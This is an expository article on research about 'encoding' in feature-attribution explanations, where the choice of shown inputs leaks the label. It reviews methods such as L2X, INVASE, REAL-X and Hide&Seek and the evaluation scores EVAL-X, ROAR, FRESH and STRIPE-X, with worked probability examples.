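# Aahlad Puli's work on feature attributions and the encoding problem in explanations

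## How can the choice of inputs reveal the label?

A feature attribution explains a prediction by marking which inputs matter to it. The inputs may be the pixels of an image, the words of a review or the entries in a patient's record, and the label to be predicted may be a digit, a sentiment or a diagnosis. Some methods give every input a score. Others show a few inputs for each case and hide the rest. Users can turn any method that ranks inputs into a selection method by setting a cut-off. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, mention uses of feature attributions that range from finding factors associated with debt default to discovering a new class of antibiotics.

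A selection method's explanation has two parts. They are the selection e(x), a string with a one for each input shown and a zero for each hidden one, and the values of the shown inputs. If a record x has three entries a, b and c and the selection is [0, 1, 1], the reader sees b and c and also learns that they are the second and third entries. Positions belong in the explanation because the meaning of a value can depend on which input it comes from. For example, a reading of 110 can be harmless as a heart rate but is almost always fatal as a body temperature in degrees Fahrenheit.

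Choosing between explanation methods requires a way to judge their explanations. A doctor can judge a marked X-ray, but only where doctors already know which parts of the image matter. The usual substitute is a prediction test, which measures how well a model can predict the label from the explanation alone. If the explanation shows the informative inputs, the model should still predict well without the others.

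Puli and colleagues describe a case where this test fails. The task is to tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. An explainer uses the patient's full record to calculate how probable pneumonia is, then shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither input has any bearing on the disease, but a doctor who knew the explainer's rule could infer that pneumonia is likely whenever height is shown, whatever its value. Prediction from this explanation is exactly as accurate as prediction from the full record, so the two irrelevant inputs pass the test. Puli and colleagues call an explanation *encoding* when the choice of inputs carries information about the label beyond the inputs' values.

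Puli became a faculty fellow and assistant professor at New York University's Center for Data Science in September 2024. He works mainly on out-of-distribution generalization, which concerns how models perform on data unlike their training data. Neil Jethani, Rajesh Ranganath and others started the line of work on the encoding problem with a 2021 paper and wrote a follow-up in 2023. Puli was not an author of either paper. Ranganath supervised Puli's doctorate, and Puli's own paper on the subject is from 2024, with him and Nhi Nguyen as equal first authors.

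### Joint training

Ordinary training can unintentionally produce an explainer like the height-and-hair one. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains two neural networks together. The first, the selector, takes the full input and picks k parts of it, where the user sets k in advance. The second, the predictor, receives the input with everything else set to zero and is trained to reproduce the label, which in this paper is the output of the model being explained. L2X is faster than older methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP because the trained selector explains a new case in a single pass, while the older methods query the original model thousands of times per case.

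Chen and colleagues wanted the selector to maximise the mutual information between the selected inputs and the label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Nobody can compute this directly for a realistic model, so they used the predictor's success as a stand-in. A year later, *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) let the number of selected inputs vary from case to case, which L2X could not do.

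Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, wrote both methods as one objective. Training maximises the average over the data of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ R(s)

Here s is the selection, m(x, s) is the input with the unselected parts masked, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label y. The term R(s) grows with the number of selected inputs, and λ sets the penalty for each one. In INVASE, R(s) is that number. L2X has no penalty and instead caps the number at k, which amounts to the same constrained problem.

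The masked input m(x, s) gives the predictor both the selected values and the positions of the masks, and the objective rewards a correct prediction whichever of the two it came from. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, note that the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if the predictor returns the true probability of the label given the selected values. Joint training instead pushes the predictor towards the probability of the label given the values *and* the fact that this particular selector chose them, and it places no limit on how much the selector's choices can reveal about the label.

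Jethani and colleagues showed an extreme case of this on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained L2X with k set to 1, so that the predictor received one pixel out of 784. It identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. No single pixel can distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had classified the image itself and encoded its answer in the pixel's position. When they scored the selected pixels with EVAL-X, which predicts the label from the pixel values without using the fact that those pixels were selected, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, report the same problem with VIBI, another jointly trained method, which reached 72% accuracy using one pixel from an irrelevant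 part of the image.

A lemma in the 2021 paper shows why a single input is enough. Suppose the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes. If at most one of D inputs is shown, there are D + 1 possible masks, one for each input and one for the empty selection, so each class can have its own mask. A selector that can determine the class can therefore encode it by showing at most one input, and the predictor can read the class from the mask and predict perfectly. Showing a second input would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the optimal selector never shows more than one.

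The loophole remains when labels are noisy. The selector then has to convey a probability for each class, which it can do by letting each mask stand for a different set of probabilities. Selecting at most two of 784 pixels already allows 307,721 distinct masks.

These results describe the optimum, which training may not reach. On the digits, INVASE selected much the same pixels whatever the digit, which Jethani and colleagues put down to poor optimisation in high dimensions. Its accuracy was 93.1%, but only 50.3% under EVAL-X, a large drop though much smaller than L2X's.

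### The same failure in text

Researchers on text classification had already met the problem. In their set-up, one network extracts a short passage from a document, called the rationale, and another classifies the document from that passage alone. In 2019, Yu and colleagues described how the two networks can coordinate on trivial patterns, which they called degeneration. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020) deals with "combinatorial shortcuts", where the masks themselves correlate with the model's output. Jethani and colleagues were therefore not the first to notice the problem, but they trace it to the objective in their lemmas, which is more worrying because better optimisation then makes the problem worse.

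*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar diagnosis for text. In an example the paper labels cherry-picked, the selector extracts only a full stop from a beer review, and the predictor correctly concludes that the review is positive about the beer's appearance. Full stops need not be correlated with the label in the full dataset. But if the selector picks a full stop from positive reviews and something else from negative ones, a full stop reliably predicts a positive label among the extracted passages. The selector can therefore create a correlation even when the dataset is clean, and methods that look for spurious correlations in the data would not detect it.

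One of Liu and colleagues' experiments is less persuasive than it looks. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review but didn't reward it for helping prediction, so it extracted more or less random text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned trivial patterns. But it also did poorly on validation data, which suggests that it had memorised much of its training set. The second predictor had not been trained on fragments, so its 58% may understate how much sentiment they contain.

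Their remedy gives better evidence. They add a third network, an attacker, which searches each review for a passage that makes the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of praise, the attacker can give it a full stop from a negative review. They then train the predictor to stay undecided on whatever the attacker finds. In all nine beer-review settings, the rationales with the attacker agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked, by up to 9 points on the F1 score (which combines precision and recall). An improvement of that size would be hard to explain if trivial patterns had played no part before.

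### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

A selector can also mislead while showing relevant inputs. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients who arrive at hospital with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging is informative about the patient's chances. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray might be more informative. Troponin is a *control-flow input*, one that determines which other inputs the label depends on. A jointly trained selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to show, and leave troponin out. The predictor then infers the troponin result from which image it received. Someone who sees a cardiac scan in the explanation cannot tell that it was selected because of a blood test.

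Their second lemma generalizes this to labels determined by a decision tree in which each branch ends in its own distinct set of inputs. A selector that shows only the inputs at the end of the path allows predictions as good as one that shows every input along it, because the set shown identifies the branch. It also shows fewer inputs, so it scores higher whenever the score penalizes each additional input. The optimal explanation therefore omits the control-flow inputs, which determine the branch.

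Chen and colleagues included such an input in their own tests of L2X. In one of their synthetic datasets, the first input determines which of two groups of four others generates the label, and they count it among the inputs that a correct explanation should select. On three datasets of this kind, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X selected the control-flow input in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. Under the lemma, both rates should be zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's selections to incomplete optimisation and L2X's to its fixed cap, which leaves room for an extra input without penalty. Their own alternative, REAL-X, selected the control-flow input every time. INVASE predicted slightly better than REAL-X, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, so a user choosing by predictive performance would have picked INVASE despite its worse explanations.

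Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, prove a broader version. They call these inputs switch features, and include any input that affects the label only through the range it falls in. Their example is a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is warmer. Temperature matters every day. Suppose the selector hides it on all warm days, and masking replaces hidden values with zero. The predictor can learn to treat the zero as meaning "warm", so it predicts as well as before while the selector selects one fewer input on every warm day. So whenever an input works through ranges like this, the selection that scores best under fixed-value masking differs from the one the method's designers wanted. The theorem drops the 2021 lemmas' requirement of either no more classes than inputs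 or branches with distinct sets of inputs, and it covers numerical outcomes as well as classes.

A corollary shows that some solution that beats the intended one leaves out the switch feature at least as often as that feature falls in its most common range, which is half the time for a feature that switches at its median. Ellinson and colleagues tested this on data with eleven random inputs, where the sign of the eleventh selects the formula that generates the label. Over 20 runs on each of three datasets, INVASE identified the switch feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. Their own method, Hide&Seek, had a median of 100%, as did REAL-X, whose predictor is trained separately on random subsets of the inputs. The missing switch feature also accounts for essentially all of INVASE's shortfall in finding relevant inputs. When Ellinson and colleagues added it back by hand, INVASE's detection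 rate rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

The corollary guarantees that a solution this bad exists, but a worse one may exist too, so one should not read too much into the match between 51% and the predicted half. In these datasets the two formulas use different inputs, so by the 2021 lemma the switch feature could never be selected at all. When Ellinson and colleagues gave the inputs a correlation of 0.1, a single run of INVASE on each dataset selected that feature only 5.9% of the time on average.

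Hide&Seek still trains the selector and predictor jointly, but it replaces each hidden input with a random value from that input's own distribution instead of a fixed zero. A hidden temperature then looks like any other temperature, so the predictor has no obvious sign that it was hidden. The selector blends each true value with a random one in some proportion, which allows the whole system to be trained with ordinary gradient methods. On one synthetic dataset, Hide&Seek took 5 seconds, REAL-X took 76 seconds, and INVASE took well over an hour.

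The authors argue that leakage is impossible in theory if the random values come from the right distribution given the inputs shown, because the masked record is then statistically like a real one. But their derivation treats the set of selected inputs as fixed, while in use the selector chooses that set based on the record. For example, an input might be positive half the time and unrelated to the others. If the selector shows it only when it is positive and a random draw replaces it otherwise, the predictor will receive a positive value three times in four. The practical version also draws each input separately and ignores correlations between them. The case for Hide&Seek therefore rests mostly on its results. It found the switch feature more than 99.4% of the time at every correlation up to 0.9. It did less well on real credit-card records with artificial labels and the customer's age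 as the switch, where it recovered 87% to 96% of the relevant inputs, but 28% to 39% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant.

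## What exactly counts as encoding?

Joint training can produce an encoding explainer, and so can a person writing the height-and-hair rule by hand, so Puli and colleagues define encoding without mentioning training. Their definition covers any rule e(x) that takes a record and returns a selection, and it depends only on what the resulting explanation reveals about the label.

For a selection v, Puli and colleagues write the values of the shown inputs as x_v. They write the explainer's choice as E_v, which equals 1 if the explainer selected exactly v for this record and 0 otherwise. A record leads to a given explanation exactly when it has the values x_v and E_v = 1, so the explanation contains no other information. If the explanation predicts the label better than the values alone do, the extra information must come from E_v.

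An explainer is *encoding* if, with positive probability, it produces an explanation for which the label y depends on E_v given x_v. The height-and-hair explainer meets this definition because a doctor who already knows the patient's height would consider pneumonia more likely after learning that the explainer chose to show height.

Puli and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to a test with two conditions. An explainer encodes if and only if both hold for some selection v and some set of values that occurs with positive probability:

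- *Unpredictability*: the values do not settle the selection, so P(E_v = 1 | x_v) is less than 1.
- *Additional information*: the selection changes the odds of the label, so P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) differs from P(y | x_v, E_v = 0).

If the values of the selected features determine the selection, a reader who knows the explainer's rule can work out the selection from them, so seeing it adds nothing. Seeing the selection also adds nothing about the label if the selection can't be predicted from those values but is unrelated to the label.

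### An example with three bits

Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with three fair coins, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label y equals a with probability 0.9 and 1 − a otherwise. If c = 0, y depends on b in the same way. The explainer shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. It never shows c, which is a control-flow input.

Suppose a = 1. Half the time c is 1, and then y is 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time y copies b, which is unrelated to a, so y is 1 with probability 0.5. This gives

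P(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

If the reader also knows that the explainer selected a, then c must be 1 and the probability rises to 0.9. If the explainer did not select a, c must be 0 and the probability falls to 0.5. The selection therefore carries additional information. It is also unpredictable, because the explainer is equally likely to select a or b when a = 1, so the explainer meets both conditions for encoding.

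Showing c as well removes the encoding. The explainer now shows a and c when c = 1, and b and c when c = 0. A reader who sees a = 1 and c = 1 still gives y = 1 a probability of 0.9, but that probability follows from the values alone. Because c = 1 also determines which pair the explainer selects, the unpredictability condition fails.

Suppose there is no noise, so y always copies the relevant bit. The bit shown in the original explanation then always equals the label, and a reader could easily be misled into concluding that one bit is enough to determine y. In fact, a and b each match y in only 75% of records. If a = 0 and b = 1, changing c from 0 to 1 changes the label from 1 to 0 and the explanation from "b = 1" to "a = 0". The explanation doesn't show c, even though c is the only input that changed.

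An explainer can encode by showing nothing. Ellinson and colleagues describe a business that sells ice cream on days of 25°C or more and sells none on cooler days. Suppose an explainer shows the temperature on cool days and hides it on warm ones. On a cool day, the temperature determines both the selection and the label, so the explanation is harmless. On a warm day, the explanation is empty, but anyone who knows when the explainer hides the temperature can infer that the business sold ice cream. Puli and colleagues' definition applies to the explainer as a whole, so this explainer counts as encoding even though its cool-day explanations are harmless. An explainer that encoded on only one day in a thousand would count too, because the definition classifies explainers as encoding or not without measuring how much information the selection carries.

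### Three forms of encoding

Researchers had described several kinds of misleading explanation before 2024, and Puli and colleagues show that their definition fits three of them.

In *position-based encoding*, the location of the selected input indicates the label. Suppose an explainer for pictures of dogs and cats selects the top-left pixel for a dog and the pixel next to it for a cat. Both pixels are always background, so their values are unrelated to the animal. If half the pictures are of dogs, a reader who knows only the top-left pixel's value gives "dog" a probability of 0.5. Once the reader also knows that the explainer selected that pixel, the probability is 1. The one-pixel digit explanations from L2X work similarly.

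In *prediction-based encoding*, the explainer first predicts the label from the whole record and then shows the input that best supports its prediction. Puli and colleagues credit this form to *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023). For example, one film review might say that the book was terrible but the film was great, and another that the book was terrible and the film was not great. An explainer limited to one word could show "great" for the first review and "terrible" for the second. The word "terrible" appears in both reviews, but the explainer selects it only when it has predicted a negative label. The explanation leaves out "not great", the phrase that determined the label, so a reader would think that the reviewer called the film terrible.

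This form is harder to spot than a background pixel because the word shown looks like a sensible reason. It also doesn't always encode. Puli and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. One is that the shown input alone doesn't determine whether the explainer would select it. If "terrible" appeared only in negative reviews, and the explainer always selected it when it appeared, this condition would fail.

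In *marginal encoding*, the explainer uses a control-flow input to select what to show but omits that input from the explanation. The three-bit explainer does this. In Puli and colleagues' picture version, each image contains two animals and a patch of colour, and the colour determines whether the top or bottom animal gives the label. The explainer shows the correct animal but hides the colour. Seeing a dog at the top is evidence for the label "dog", but weaker evidence than if the reader also knew that the top animal determines the label. The chest-pain explanation that omits troponin has the same structure.

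Puli and colleagues also tested the three forms in a simulation that adds two irrelevant bits to the coin example. They trained decision trees to predict from the shown values whether the explainer would select those inputs. On records where it had selected them, the trees were right only 51% to 61% of the time, so the values fell far short of determining the selection. The probability of the label also changed with the selection in all three forms, most in the position-based one.

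### What you see is what you get

For an explainer that does not encode, the definition implies that

P(y | explanation) = P(y | x_v)

for all explanations except perhaps a set with probability zero. A reader can therefore take the shown values as ordinary evidence, without knowing how the explainer chose them. Puli and colleagues call this the "what you see is what you get" property. If a doctor sees a blood pressure and a heart rate, the right estimate of the patient's risk is simply the risk among all patients with those two readings. With an encoding explainer, the right estimate is the risk among those patients for whom the explainer would have shown these two readings, which the doctor usually cannot work out.

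Avoiding encoding does not make an explanation useful. An explainer that always shows the same input never encodes, because everyone knows the selection in advance. In the three-bit example, always showing c is transparent but useless, since c on its own is unrelated to y. Always showing a is somewhat better, but it gives the reader only the 0.7 and no hint that b and c matter.

An explainer can also vary its selection without encoding. Suppose it tosses a fourth coin, unrelated to everything else, and shows a for heads and b for tails. The values do not determine the selection, so the unpredictability condition holds. But when a = 1, learning that the explainer selected a leaves the probability of y = 1 at 0.7, because the toss is unrelated to the label. The additional-information condition therefore fails, and the explainer does not encode. This seems right, since a reader who ignores the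 selection loses no information about the label.

In their abstract, Puli and colleagues make the stronger claim that non-encoding explanations contain all the informative inputs used to produce them. This is true only if "informative" means informative once the reader knows the shown values. Suppose the label y is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, and the explainer uses the first coin to choose which of two irrelevant inputs to show. The first coin alone is unrelated to y, so the selection reveals nothing about y and the explainer does not encode. Yet the two coins together determine y, and the explanation shows neither, even though the explainer used one. The definition guarantees that readers can trust the values they see, but an explanation that meets it can still omit inputs that matter.

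### Explaining the data or the model

Whether an explainer encodes depends on where the labels come from. An analyst needs the diagnoses in the patient data to learn which symptoms indicate a disease, but needs a diagnostic model's outputs for those patients to learn what the model relies on. Jethani and colleagues allowed for both kinds of label in 2021. Puli and colleagues complain that the literature often blends the two, and their definition applies to either kind, depending on which joint distribution of inputs and labels is used.

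The same explanations can encode relative to the data's labels but not relative to a model's outputs, so a claim that a method does or doesn't encode is incomplete unless it specifies which is meant. For example, the three-bit explainer shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Suppose someone has trained a poor model that ignores b and c and copies a with probability 0.9. The explainer encodes relative to the data, but not relative to the model's outputs. Because the model ignores c, learning c from the selection would not change anyone's estimate of the output. The explanations are still poor, since half of them show a bit that the model never uses.

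### Label leakage

The definition assumes that the explainer receives only the inputs. Some explainers also receive the label, which Puli and colleagues leave to future work. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (*Don't be fooled*, 2023) had already studied that case under the name *label leakage*.

They call a method *class-dependent* if the user must name a class and the explanation can change with the class named. Most popular methods work this way, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. SHAP scores an input by how much adding it to different subsets of the other inputs changes the predicted probability of the named class. This becomes a problem when the user names the true label, because the explanation can then leave out whatever counts against that label. In an example from the paper, a patient's discharge summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain", and the patient has a 55% chance of returning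 to hospital. Without the word "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%.

A small example in their proof shows the mechanism. A number x₁ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a second input is always ½, and y is 1 with probability x₁/2 + ¼. If x₁ = 0.2, the full record gives y = 1 a probability of 0.35. The explainer may show only one input. When the true label is 0, it shows x₁, and the reader gives that label a probability of 0.65. When the true label is 1, it shows the constant, and the reader gives that label a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.35. The explanation predicts the true label at least as well as the full record does, and sometimes better.

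Encoding cannot do this, because an encoding explainer has only the record to work from. It conveys information from inputs that it hides, so its explanations can at best match the full record on average. An explainer that has access to the true label can convey information that is in none of the inputs. Leakage also shows up when a reader uses only the shown values, as in the example above, whereas encoded information is missing from those values.

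Users can avoid leakage by naming the class that the model predicts, since the model computes it from the inputs. The explainer then depends only on the inputs, so Puli and colleagues' definition applies again, but the explainer can still mislead. In another of the 2023 paper's examples, the model always predicts class 1. The true probability of class 1 is 100% if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 50% otherwise. x₁ is 1 four times in five. The explainer shows x₁ if it is 1 and shows x₂ if not. When both inputs are 0, a reader who sees only x₂ = 0 would put the probability of class 1 at 90%, but given both inputs it is 50%. This explainer encodes by Puli and colleagues' test. A reader who knew its rule would infer from the missing x₁ that x₁ = 0, and would arrive at the correct 50%.

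Jethani and colleagues recommend *distribution-aware* methods, which favour inputs that keep the predicted probabilities of all classes close to those from the full record. SHAP-KL, their version of SHAP, scores subsets of inputs by this closeness, measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of by the probability of one class. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce such scores in a single pass. These methods do not use the true label, so they cannot leak it. That alone does not rule out encoding, since the three-bit explainer does not use the label either.

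They compared ten methods on three clinical tasks: detecting a conduction fault in 21,430 heart recordings, grading diabetic eye disease in 88,702 retinal images, and predicting readmission from 5,926 discharge summaries. For each method, they kept a growing share of the highest-scoring inputs and measured how well a model trained on random subsets predicted the label from them. On all three tasks, when the class-dependent methods received the true label, many of them selected subsets from which the model predicted that label better than it did from the full input.

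Errors in the evaluating model could also produce this result. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL give a rough idea of how large such errors are, because any gain they appear to show over the full record must be an error. On two tasks, one of them showed a gain, but it was smaller than the gains from the class-dependent methods. This makes leakage the more likely cause, though the evaluating model's errors may differ between the subsets that different methods choose.

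The case for the remedy is weaker when the class-dependent methods use the predicted class. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the true label over all subset sizes, where values closer to zero are better. SHAP-S is the class-dependent counterpart of SHAP-KL.

| Task | SHAP-S | SHAP-KL | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.068 (REAL-X) |
| Retinal images | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.400 (FastSHAP-KL) |
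| Discharge summaries | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.614 (LIME and SHAP-S) |

SHAP-KL is clearly better than SHAP-S only on the heart recordings. On the other two tasks, their 95% confidence intervals overlap. REAL-X, which is also distribution-aware, scored only slightly better than Grad-CAM (−0.069) on the heart recordings, came second to last on the retinal images and failed to train on the text. Jethani and colleagues therefore recommend distribution-aware methods over methods that use the true label, but make no general recommendation between distribution-aware methods and those that use the predicted label.

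They also defend using class-dependent methods to answer questions about a single class. A chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria growing can specify that outcome as the class for every molecule. The class is then the same whatever the true label, so it cannot reveal the label.

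## Which evaluations detect encoding?

Applying the definition directly requires the true probability of the label given many different subsets of the inputs. In practice, people compare explainers by a score, and Puli and colleagues set two standards for such a score. An evaluation is a *weak detector* of encoding if its best-scoring explanations never encode. It is a *strong detector* if it scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. A strong detector is also a weak one, because an encoding explanation can't get the best score if every non-encoding explanation scores higher. Weak detection is enough for someone who can find the best possible explanation, but choosing between two imperfect ones requires strong detection.

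In the three-coin example, the encoding explainer shows only the relevant bit (a when c = 1, b when c = 0). The example is small enough to calculate every score exactly.

### ROAR and FRESH

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. The evaluator removes the inputs the explanation selected from every record and trains a new model on what remains. The explanation scores higher the worse this model predicts the label, because a good explanation should select the inputs that help predict the label.

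When c = 1, removing the encoding explainer's selection leaves b and c, which don't help predict y without a. The new model therefore does no better than chance, and the same happens when c = 0. ROAR thus gives the encoding explainer the best possible score, the same score as an explainer that also shows c. It also ranks the encoding explainer above a non-encoding explainer that always shows only c, because removing c leaves a and b, which still help predict y. When they agree, y matches them with probability 0.9. ROAR is therefore neither a strong detector nor a weak one.

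FRESH, introduced by Sarthak Jain and colleagues in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), trains and tests a new text classifier on only the text that an explanation selects. The first version of Puli and colleagues' paper, from November 2024, incorrectly describes it as a relative of ROAR that deletes the selected inputs instead of masking them and then predicts from the rest. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) uses FRESH to compare attribution methods. With words chosen by DeepLift, the classifier reached an F1 score of 97.1 on Yelp reviews, against 96.9 for a model given the full text.

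The mismatch undermines the published proof for FRESH but not its conclusion. In the coin example, a classifier that receives only the encoding explainer's bit can predict that y equals it and be right 90% of the time, even if the input doesn't show whether the bit is a or b. No classifier can do better with the full record, so this explainer also gets the best possible FRESH score. It does so because the explanation predicts well, which is the opposite of the reason in the paper. In ROAR, it scores well because the remainder predicts badly. A FRESH score as good as the full text's, like the one on Yelp, is therefore compatible with encoding.

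Jethani and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model retrained on masked inputs can learn whatever code the explainer uses. They designed their evaluation, EVAL-X, to prevent this.

### Why the best EVAL-X score rules out encoding

EVAL-X also trains a new model, but on random subsets of the inputs. For each training record, a separate coin toss decides whether to keep or mask each input. The tosses have nothing to do with the record, so the pattern of masks carries no information about the label, and the model has only the remaining values to learn from. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns P(y | x_v), the true probability of the label given the values, for any selection v. Puli and colleagues score an explainer by the average log-probability that this model gives to the true label:

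EVAL-X(e) = average of log P(y | x_v), where v = e(x)

An explainer that shows the whole record gets the highest possible score. An explainer's shortfall from that maximum is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label's probabilities given the full record and those given only the shown values. This divergence is never negative, so an explainer reaches the maximum only if its shown values always give the same probabilities as the full record.

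Such an explainer can't encode. The record determines the selection, so once the shown values give the same label probabilities as the record, learning that E_v = 1 cannot change them. P(y | x_v) is a weighted average of the probabilities when E_v = 1 and when E_v = 0. If the probabilities when E_v = 1 equal this average, then either those when E_v = 0 do too, and the selection adds no information about the label, or E_v = 0 never happens with these values, and the values determine the selection. EVAL-X is therefore a weak detector.

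In the coin example the maximum is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33. An explainer reaches it by showing the relevant bit together with c. The encoding explainer falls short. When it shows a = 1, the evaluating model gives y = 1 a probability of 0.7, but the true frequency in these records is 0.9, so the score is

0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

Now suppose an explanation may show only one input. The maximum score of −0.33 requires two inputs, so it is unattainable. Always showing c scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, and always showing a scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or −0.61. Both explainers are non-encoding and score worse than the encoding explainer, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector. Puli and colleagues also prove that no one-input explainer beats the encoding explainer's score of −0.44. Some others match it, because showing either bit scores the same when a and b agree, but they all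 encode too. Anyone who uses EVAL-X to search for the best short explanation will therefore end up with an encoding one. This is a serious weakness, since people usually want short explanations.

### Gaming the scores

Hsia and colleagues challenged EVAL-X using film reviews. Their first method predicts a review's sentiment and then shows the k words in it that are most typical of the predicted class. They count these explanations as encoding because the method uses the original model only for its prediction. Jethani and colleagues had suggested that encoding would sharply reduce accuracy under EVAL-X, and Hsia and colleagues set the cut-off at a 10% drop. The original model was right on 92.5% of reviews. Under EVAL-X, accuracy was 61.5% with one-word explanations, which failed the test, but 83.7% with ten words, which passed, and 92.4% with a hundred words.

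The second method exploits the evaluating model. Someone with the model's weights can search a review for a single word that makes it output the desired label, and so match the original accuracy exactly. To do this without the weights, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and took a majority vote. They report that these explanations passed the accuracy test with 50 or more words, and the AUROC (area under the ROC curve) test at every length.

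The weak detection theorem answers part of this, because it concerns log-probabilities, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, as Jethani and colleagues had. Accuracy depends on which label gets the highest probability and AUROC on how the model ranks cases, so neither measures how confident the model is. In the coin example, the encoding explainer's accuracy under EVAL-X is 90%, the same as the full record's, and only its log-probability is worse. Puli and colleagues found the same in simulations, where several encoding explainers had the best possible accuracy and AUROC, so EVAL-X can fail even as a weak detector when it uses these measures.

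The rest of the criticism is valid. A 10% cut-off accepts explanations that score close to the best, and weak detection guarantees nothing about those. The second method also depends on errors in the trained evaluator, while the theorem assumes there are none. The first method is a less clear case, because words typical of positive reviews are real evidence that a review is positive. An explanation with a hundred of them may deserve much of its score.

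Hsia and colleagues also attacked two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. *Sufficiency* compares the model's confidence given only the explanation with its confidence given the full text. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in confidence when the explanation is removed from the text. Both require the model to process fragments unlike ordinary documents, so Hsia and colleagues put a detector in front of the model to recognise them. The combined system answers with full confidence when it receives an explanation and with none when it receives the remainder, and it passes ordinary text to the original model.

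The two scores can add up to at most 1. On film reviews, adding the detector raised the average total over four explanation methods from 0.14 to 0.78, though the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. One of the four methods, which highlighted random words, scored 0.77 with the detector, while LIME, the best real method, scored 0.37 without it. This trick changes the model, not the explainer, so it isn't encoding, but it means a high ERASER score is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

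### Adding a penalty

EVAL-X ignores the information in the selection, but it doesn't penalise an explainer for putting information there. Puli and colleagues add a penalty, based on a quantity they call the ENCODE-METER:

ENCODE-METER(e) = average of I(y; E_v | x_v)

Here I is the mutual information between the label and the explainer's choice, given the values shown, and the average runs over the explanations that the explainer produces. Mutual information is zero when two things are independent and positive otherwise. The ENCODE-METER is therefore zero exactly when the explainer does not encode. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts it with a weight α:

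STRIPE-X(e) = EVAL-X(e) − α × ENCODE-METER(e)

In the coin example, suppose the encoding explainer shows a = 1. Given only that value, y = 1 has a probability of 0.7, and the uncertainty about y is 0.611 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). If the reader also learns whether the explainer selected a, the probability becomes 0.9 or 0.5, each half the time, and the average uncertainty falls by about 0.102 nats, to 0.509. By symmetry, the drop is the same for every explanation this explainer gives, so its ENCODE-METER is 0.102. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use in all their experiments, its STRIPE-X score is −0.44 − 20 × 0.102, or about −2.48.

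The table compares four explainers by average log-probability. Lower is better for ROAR, which scores the inputs the explanation leaves out, and higher is better for the other evaluations.

| Inputs shown | Encodes? | ROAR | FRESH | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant bit and c | No | −0.69 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Relevant bit only | Yes | −0.69 | −0.33 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
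| Always a | No | −0.51 | −0.61 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.51 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues give the EVAL-X scores of −0.44 and −0.69 in a proof. The other figures are new calculations from the definitions of the four evaluations. The ENCODE-METER value and the values of α given below for this example are also new calculations.

### The entropy floor

The score of −0.69 for always showing c is the lowest that any non-encoding explainer can get here. Because the selection adds nothing to the values when an explainer does not encode, its EVAL-X score is minus the uncertainty about y that remains once the reader has the explanation:

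EVAL-X(e) = −H(y | explanation) = −H(y) + I(y; explanation)

H(y) is the label's entropy, the uncertainty about it before anyone sees an explanation. Mutual information is never negative, so the score is at least −H(y). A non-encoding explainer has an ENCODE-METER of zero, so its STRIPE-X score has the same lower bound for any α. If the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, that bound is −ln 2, or about −0.69.

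Any score below the floor is therefore a sign of encoding, and this test can be used without knowing how the explainer works. Sometimes the test works even without the penalty. For example, an explainer might always show the *irrelevant* bit, which is b when c = 1 and a when c = 0. The evaluating model's prediction depends on that bit even though it is uninformative in these records, and the EVAL-X score is 0.5 ln 0.7 + 0.5 ln 0.3, or −0.78.

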